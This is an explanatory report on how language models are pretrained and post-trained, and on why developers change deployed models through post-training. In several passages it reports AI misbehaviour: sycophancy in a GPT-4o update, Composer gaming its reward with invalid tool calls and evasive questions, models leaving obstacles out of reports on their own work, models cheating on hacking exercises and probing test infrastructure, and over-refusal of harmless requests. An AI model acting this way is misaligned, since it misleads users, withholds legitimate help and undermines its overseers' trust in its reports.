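# Why developers change a deployed language model's behaviour by post-training and not by continued pretraining

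## What are pretraining, continued pretraining and post-training?

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text produces a passage of writing. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. This stage usually takes most of the computing time. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Continued pretraining applies the same kind of training as pretraining to a model that has already been pretrained, using new raw text.

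Developers who want to change a deployed model's tone or refusals, or make it follow instructions better, usually redo or extend its post-training. They rarely resume training on raw text. This report covers why they make that choice and whether the evidence on what each kind of training changes and damages supports it.

### Tokens, weights and the next-token loss

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has 250,624 tokens in five of the six open models that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Developers state the size of a training run in tokens, but these counts are only roughly comparable across models because tokenizers split text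 differently. For example, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for the model of the same name, whose tokenizer can combine several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in the paper's comparison.

Everything a model learns is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion of them. Training changes the weights so as to lower a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text in front of it. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, the next-token loss is

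$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same quantity without the minus sign, as something to maximise.) Take the sentence "Paris is in France", and suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives these invented probabilities:

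| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Paris | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Paris | is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Paris is | in | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Paris is in | France | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The total loss is about 12.0, or 3.0 per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every position would score the same. The text supplies the right answer at each position, so nobody has to label it. The loss doesn't measure whether the sentence is true, polite or a reply to anyone.

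To lower the loss, the training software works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower it, and by how much. This list of slopes is the gradient. The software then moves all the weights a little way downhill, and that is one gradient step. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write it as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

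where $J$ is the average loss on the training data and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. After a step on the sentence above, the model might give "France" a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.60, and the loss on that token would fall from 0.51 to 0.48. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps in pretraining, each computed on about 34 million tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.00014. Real runs use a refinement of the formula, an optimizer named AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and sizes each weight's step accordingly.

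The learning rate usually changes over a run. For the smaller of the two model sizes that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe in *Olmo 3* (2025), it rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of that. A high rate early in the run speeds up learning, and a low rate at the end lets the weights settle. Anyone who resumes training on a finished model therefore has to decide how far to raise the rate again.

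### The stages in order

**Pretraining** applies the next-token loss to every token of a very large and varied body of text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers usually use 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that they collect and filter 10 to 20 times as much as they use. Recent open models fall within that range. Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 7.1 trillion, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 33 trillion. Some pretraining text is now synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it, including about 10 trillion of the tokens used for K2-Horizon.

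Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Lambert shows how this differs from an assistant with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if continuing a list. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after post-training by the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush in a full sentence, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give another example. Asked "What is 2+2?", a base model answered "Four", added that the number becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and moved on to a physics question in Chinese. The post-trained model answered that 2 + 2 equals 4. The base model gave the right answer in both examples, so the visible improvement from post-training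 was in the form of the reply.

Most developers now add a **mid-training** stage before post-training. Liu and colleagues point out that the term has no standard definition. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found three developers using the term for three different things: adding languages and long documents (phi-3.5), a controlled shift in the data (Yi-Lightning), and lowering the learning rate while changing the data mix (OLMo 2). The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) counts it as the first part of post-training. A workable definition is a planned stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected data, such as code, mathematics or long documents, usually with some general text mixed in. The model is still trained with the next-token loss.

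The number of tokens varies about as much as the definitions do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls 100 to 500 billion typical. Laguna used roughly 60 billion, and the largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports 120 billion for DeepSeek-V3, all used to teach the model to handle longer documents.

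Mid-training has also made base models less distinct from assistants. The Olmo 3 developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning at this stage, and the K2 Team included records of models carrying out tasks, already in its chat format. A base model from 2026 has therefore been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and will often behave less like an almanac than Lambert's example suggests.

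**Continued pretraining** takes a model that has already finished pretraining and trains it on new raw text with the same loss. Mid-training also uses that loss, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats the two names as synonyms. Tu and colleagues separate them by intent. In their account, mid-training is part of the original plan, keeps a share of the earlier data and continues the earlier learning-rate schedule. Continued pretraining happens later, usually to teach the model a particular subject or language, and often does neither of those things. Liu and colleagues reserve the term for runs with no general text, which is narrower than common usage, since most people also apply it to runs that mix in some older text.

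*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that after such a run, a model named Evon was fluent in the target languages and subject areas but not yet an assistant. Its developers left that training to the next stage.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains on example prompts paired with the responses that the developer wants. When the examples are instructions, developers also call it instruction tuning. For a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, the loss is

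$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the pretraining loss, except that the sum runs over only the response tokens. If the prompt is "Where is Paris?" and the response is "In France.", the model uses the question as context, but only its predictions of "In", "France" and the full stop count towards the loss, so it isn't trained to write questions. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model learns to produce the marker that closes its own turn, which is why an assistant stops when it has answered. In Evon's case, the model learned at this stage to follow a request, call outside tools, keep up a conversation and reply in the language and script the user asked for.

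The amount of data used for supervised fine-tuning has grown quickly. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. The Laguna models made three passes of roughly 40 billion tokens each, and the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3 used for mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning still uses much less data than pretraining. Those 330 billion tokens equal about 2% of the 15.1 trillion that the same model was trained on in its first stage.

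**Reinforcement learning** needs prompts and a way of scoring answers, but no example answers to copy. The model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore trains on tokens it has just produced. For K2-Horizon, the model might work with a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (an isolated computer where it can run code), with an automatic checker to judge the outcome. A modest number of prompts can be enough, because each can yield many responses. InstructGPT used about 100,000, and the corresponding stage of Tülu 3 used about 10,000. Many developers use a related method, direct preference optimization, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It trains the model on pairs of responses, one marked as better.

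The order of steps within post-training varies. DeepSeek fine-tuned a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, improved each with reinforcement learning, and then trained one model to imitate them all. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first, merged the resulting specialists by combining their weights, and finished with supervised fine-tuning to fix what the merged model still did badly.

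Ettinger and colleagues report in unusual detail how long it took to train their 32-billion-weight model. Pretraining, including mid-training and the long-document stage, took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Post-training also used fewer processors for much of that time, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in days. The 9 days include trying several learning rates for each post-training stage, because nobody can yet calculate the right settings in advance.

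### Behaviour, capability and knowledge

Further training can change a model's behaviour, capability and knowledge. Behaviour is how the model responds by default, including its tone, the format and length of its answers, what it refuses and whether it follows instructions. Capability is what the model can do when prompted suitably, such as solving an equation or repairing a program. Knowledge is the set of facts the model can reproduce in response to at least one prompt.

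Developers often measure how well a model follows instructions with IFEval, a test built from instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum length or a required word. The score is the percentage of instructions the model follows. A response can pass even if it is false or badly written, and a model that scores high may not follow other kinds of instructions as well. For example, Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B scores 86.5 on IFEval but 37.3 on IFBench, another test of instruction-following.

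The same comparison shows that two models can be close on one of the three and far apart on another. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an older model, scores 85.8 on IFEval, almost the same as Qwen 3. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it scores 4.6 against Qwen 3's 80.8. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, it scores higher than Qwen 3, 37.2 to 30.7. Some of the gap in mathematics may come from a difference in behaviour, because Qwen 3 writes out long reasoning before it answers and OLMo 2 does not. A behaviour can bring out a capability, so the two are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

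Refusals are harder cases because the user sees only that no answer came, which also happens when a model lacks the fact. Lambert mentions models that decline to explain "how to kill a linux process". In the Linux operating system, killing a process means stopping a running program, and the command for it appears in many manuals and forum posts of the kind that pretraining data contain. The model has very probably learned the answer and withholds it because the request resembles a violent one, which is called over-refusal.

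Rewording the request is the obvious way to check whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but fails to use it. If the model then explains how to stop a running program in Linux, it already had the knowledge and the fault was in its behaviour. If it still fails, the result is ambiguous, because a different prompt might still work. Tests can show that a model has a piece of knowledge or a capability much more firmly than they can show that it lacks one. The same caution applies to reports that further training has made a model "forget" something.

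## How do developers change a model that people are already using?

Few developers describe in detail how they change a model after its release. OpenAI did so in May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, after an update to GPT-4o had gone wrong. The company had put the model into ChatGPT a year earlier and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each of which involved new post-training.

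### GPT-4o and the update of April 2025

For these updates, OpenAI often tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored each response on several criteria, such as whether it was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it fitted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

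OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. This suggests that the company reran post-training for each update instead of training the released version a little more, but its account doesn't confirm this. One of the April 2025 changes involved "fresher data", and OpenAI doesn't say whether it added that data through post-training or further pretraining. The account therefore shows that OpenAI used post-training to change the model's personality, but it doesn't rule out further pretraining as well.

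The April update also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes replies like it more likely.

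The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when that made it less candid. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so that reward plausibly contributed to the sycophancy but hasn't been established as a cause.

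OpenAI had run four kinds of checks before the release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, which flattery is not.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
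- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. In hindsight, the A/B test was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added as a reward. A model trained to win quick approval would tend to do well on it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

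OpenAI fixed the problem much faster than it diagnosed the cause. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. That reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. At the end of that week OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong in training.

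OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it had saved a checkpoint. Restoring it removed the flattery along with whatever the update had improved, and couldn't undo the advice that people had already received from a service with 500 million weekly users. Preventing such side effects is harder, because each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. Afterwards it concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch and added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

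OpenAI still updates models in place. Its *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were already in use.

### Composer and training on live use

Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, has shortened the update cycle from months to hours. The company makes a code editor (since renamed Grok Build) with its own model, Composer, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions.

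Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current checkpoint. Software turns their reactions into rewards, and a training run then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release an improved version several times a day.

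The speed also helps training by keeping the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the model learns from its own responses. Over a longer cycle, it would learn from the successes and mistakes of an older version. Jackson and colleagues expect this would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

An A/B test of Composer 1.5 found modest gains. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give the number of five-hour cycles that produced these gains, so readers can't tell from them how much a single update achieves.

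Jackson and colleagues also describe two side effects of training on live use. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The other side effect arose because the reward depended partly on the code that Composer wrote. The model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Each question looked reasonable on its own, but the rate of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

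Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with under live training, because real users want their work done and will complain. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. The GPT-4o update is a warning that the reward may not capture this, since users approved of what they were getting, at least at first. Cursor is probably in a safer position, because whether an edit survives in someone's code is better evidence of its quality than a thumbs-up is of the quality of advice, but its reward still had two loopholes.

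Few companies could easily copy the method because it needs a great deal of quick feedback. Most Composer users respond to an edit within an hour. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call that approach unusual and say most other providers train on fixed datasets. As Composer takes on longer tasks, its users may respond only every few hours, so Cursor is adapting the method to slower feedback.

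Cursor also makes larger releases, such as Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model starts from the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, and some of its training targeted communication style and how much effort it puts into a task. A single score at the end of a long task is a poor way to correct one confusing explanation in the middle, so Cursor inserted a short hint where the model had gone wrong, recorded how the hint changed the next-token probabilities, and trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This training targeted that one turn directly, while the ordinary reward still covered the whole task.

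### Five levers, ranked by cost and reach

A developer who wants different behaviour from a released model has roughly five options. The table puts the cheapest first.

| Lever | What the developer changes | Main cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions placed before each conversation | Writing and testing the text | Only products that use the prompt |
| Separate filter | A program that screens requests or replies | Building it and running it on the traffic | Can block or redirect, but can't improve a reply |
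| Post-training | The model's weights | New examples or rewards, training and testing | The model's default behaviour everywhere |
| Continued pretraining | The model's weights | Training on raw text, usually followed by post-training | Knowledge and languages, with effects on behaviour too |
| New pretraining | The whole model | Most of the cost of a new model | Everything |

The quickest way is to change the system prompt, and OpenAI used prompt-level instructions again in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file that had stopped part of a task, when reporting on their own work. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This fix needs no new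 weights, but it applies only inside Codex. Anyone who uses the models elsewhere has to supply similar instructions or accept the default behaviour.

Prompts also fail in ways that are hard to predict. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under the prompt than without it. Some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. An instruction about tone may well be easier to enforce, since being rude doesn't help a model complete its task.

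Filters suit a narrower set of problems and work best when the developer can specify exactly what to block. For example, OpenAI publishes separate documentation for a filter that classifies images of child sexual abuse. Filters help little with flattery or missed instructions, because blocking a bad answer doesn't give the user a good one. Developers can also combine a filter with training, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

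Post-training takes the fewest resources of the methods that change a model's default behaviour without a reminder in the prompt. Because it changes the defaults, it suits tone, refusals and instruction-following, but a mistake can also affect many conversations. New pretraining can change even more of a model's behaviour, but developers use it to build the next model. OpenAI reports that it made changes for alignment throughout the training of GPT-6 Astra, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Developers could not change the pretraining mix of a finished model in a few days.

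### What each stage costs

Many people think post-training is cheap because of figures like those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, counted the hours each training stage took on GPUs, the processors developers use to train these models, and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage of DeepSeek-V3 | GPU hours | Cost | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
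| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 95.6% |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |

On these numbers, DeepSeek could have repeated the post-training more than 500 times for the price of one new pretraining run. The comparison makes post-training look somewhat cheaper than it was, because the table leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as well as the training of DeepSeek-R1, a separate model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate in part of its post-training.

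According to the same report, DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours for each trillion tokens of pretraining. At that rate, continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens would take 18,000 GPU hours and cost $36,000, between three and four times as much as the post-training. A run on 10 billion tokens would take 1,800 GPU hours, less than the post-training took. So continued pretraining on its own isn't always more expensive than post-training. It ranks higher in the table of levers mainly because the developer usually has to post-train the model again afterwards, as Evon's developers did, and so pays for both.

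More recent models cost much more to post-train. Just to choose a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues ran four candidates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to about 36,900 GPU hours, or $74,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price, which is more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training. The $74,000 is also close to 3% of the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for training their 32-billion-weight model, and it doesn't include any preference training or reinforcement learning. They write that post-training as a whole took a "non-trivial share" of the GPU hours, though pretraining still took most of them. Testing adds to the cost because a reasoning model writes at length before it answers and every checkpoint must be tested.

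Cursor is at the other extreme. It scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20 times between the first Composer and Composer 1.5, according to a company statement quoted in *SpaceX Purchases Cursor, a Claude Code and OpenAI Codex Competitor*. Cursor reports on its *Composer* page that 85% of the total computation for Composer 2.5 went into the training it added to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That is nearly six times as much as went into Kimi K2.5 itself. The 85% covers "additional training and RL", and Cursor did some continued pretraining, so the share for post-training alone is lower by an unknown amount.

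The three developers counted different things, and Cursor started from someone else's base model, so these figures don't establish a trend. They still show that post-training is no longer always cheap. It was cheap for DeepSeek-V3, but that description is doubtful for Olmo 3 and probably wrong for Composer 2.5.

An update may still cost far less than a model's whole post-training, since the developer can reuse the prompts, rewards and tests from last time. Neither OpenAI's account of GPT-4o nor Cursor's account of its five-hour cycle includes a price, so the size of the saving is unclear. But expensive post-training doesn't make continued pretraining better value for changing behaviour. If the model has to be post-trained again after training on the raw text, any increase in the cost of post-training makes both methods more expensive.

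## How does post-training change tone and task-following?

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can freeze cooked rice. The model answers directly 10% of the time ("Yes, but cool it quickly first"). The other 90% of the time, it rambles about the history of refrigeration before answering. It can already produce the right answer, so the fault is in its behaviour. A developer could correct this by showing the model better answers, by asking people to compare pairs of answers, or by scoring the model's own answers. This example is simple enough to use in the mathematics.

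### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning applies the next-token loss only to the response. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses this loss on expert solutions to physics problems, and lowering it makes the expert's solution a more likely reply. For the rice question, the developer would write direct answers to many short questions. Each gradient step would make such answers more likely, leaving less probability for rambling ones.

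Developers have to decide which tokens count as the response. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) computes the loss on the assistant's replies and tool calls, but not on the user's instructions or the tools' output. The model therefore learns to run a search without learning to make up the results.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer to every training prompt, and its loss has no term that directly penalizes bad answers. It reduces rambling only by making answers like the training examples more likely.

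### Turning comparisons into a reward

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The standard way to use such judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a reward $r$ and assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

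When two responses have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. If the direct answer's reward is 2 units higher than the rambling one's, they choose the direct answer 88% of the time.

Nobody can observe these rewards, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to produce one number instead of text. For each pair, its loss is

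$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer 2 units ahead, the loss falls to 0.13. Only the gaps matter, since adding 100 to both rewards would change nothing.

Reward models measure people's preferences only roughly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group about 70% of the time. A reward can also consistently favour the wrong thing, as users' thumbs-up ratings may have done in the GPT-4o update.

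### Maximising reward without moving too far

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that earn a high reward. In its classic form it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it:

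$$\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises the new model for moving away from the old one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best possible model gives only the response with the highest reward, or divides its probability among responses that tie for the highest. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. A single response might do no harm for a question about rice, but a user who asked for a poem would get the same poem every time.

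The objective has an exact solution for any one prompt. Leaving out $x$ to save space, and using the fact that $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two terms combine into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The products in the denominator don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, gives a proper distribution:

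$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best model's probability for each response is therefore the old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

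If the direct answer to the rice question scores 2 and the rambling one scores 0, the rambling answer's factor is 1, so its share stays at 0.90 before rescaling.

| β | Factor for the direct answer | Direct share before rescaling | Final probability of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 2,203 | 99.96% |

When β is 1, the model still rambles more than half the time because the objective subtracts the KL divergence from the reward. When it answers directly 45% of the time, the average reward is 0.90 and the KL divergence is 0.41, so the objective is 0.49. A model that always answered directly would get the full reward of 2, but a KL penalty of 2.30 would bring its objective to −0.30, below the original model's 0.20.

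Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The old model supplies the prior probabilities, the reward acts as evidence, and the new model is the result of combining them.

### A shortcut to the same optimum

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is slow and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. They rearranged the formula for $\pi^*$ to give the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

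$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the change in the logarithm of a response's probability, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss is then

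$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The table's first row shows that this works. The direct answer rises from 10% to 45%, which gives a $\Delta$ of 1.51, and the rambling answer falls from 90% to 55%, which gives a $\Delta$ of −0.49. The gap between them is 2, exactly the difference in reward.

The two routes lead to the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices and there are plenty of comparisons, but real training runs stop well short of any optimum. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on two of their tests stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so they tuned the amount of preference data.

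Another of their experiments shows that a model can learn more from comparing answers than from imitating them. They fine-tuned an early Olmo 3 model on answers written by Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, perhaps because it had already trained on better answers. They then paired the same answers with worse ones from a much smaller Qwen model and trained the original Olmo checkpoint to prefer the better answer in each pair. The average rose to 72.9, but the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, so these pairs improved reasoning and coding but weakened instruction-following somewhat.

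### Why the method favours behaviour the model already has

The formula multiplies the old model's probability for each response by a factor, so a response with zero probability stays impossible. Real models assign at least a tiny probability to every response, but very rare responses are still hard to make common. If β is 0.5 and a response has a probability of one in a billion, it needs a reward advantage of more than 10 units to reach even odds, while the direct answer about rice needs 1.1.

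This is harder still because the model has to write a response before the software can score it. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward. Suppose a direct answer earns 1 and a rambling one earns 0, and the model writes eight answers about rice, two of them direct. The average is 0.25, so the update makes the direct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the rambling ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight ramble, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This would happen 43% of the time if the model started out answering directly 10% of the time. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and draw new ones.

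Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts because it can only reinforce responses the model already produces. Suppose a railway changes its timetable after a model's pretraining. A reward can mark each wrong departure time as wrong, but it doesn't contain the right one, so the model can only find it by guessing. Tone is much easier to teach, because nearly every base model was trained on many short, polite answers and already produces some. Supervised fine-tuning is less restricted, since the developer can put the new time into the example response. But someone then has to turn each fact into a prompt and an answer, whereas continued pretraining can use the timetable's existing text.

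*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment that fits this account. An assistant with 4 billion weights was trained on about 320 prompts, each with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written by experts. Another model marked the responses for about $12 in total. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the average response became a third shorter. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. The experiment was one short run, and scores on the training prompts began to fall after the third pass.

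The formula describes an ideal that current practice doesn't follow exactly. Ettinger and colleagues, like many developers now, left the KL penalty out of their reinforcement learning because it restricts how far each update can go, and they report that training stayed stable. The model still starts from its old probabilities and learns only from responses it writes, and the software caps the size of each update. These features favour existing behaviour even without the penalty, but they don't guarantee the exact proportions in the table.

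### Every strategy that works, or only those shown

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues used similar mathematics in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They treated each response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning ended up amplifying every strategy that solved the training problems, while supervised fine-tuning reinforced only the strategies in the demonstrations.

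Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and only A and B work. A and B earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratio at 5 to 2. With a very small KL penalty, A ends up at 71%, B at 29% and C near zero. If every demonstration happens to use B, supervised fine-tuning instead drives B towards 100% and removes A, even though A works just as well. In the researchers' model, removing the KL penalty also reduces variety, because only the likeliest working strategy (here A) survives.

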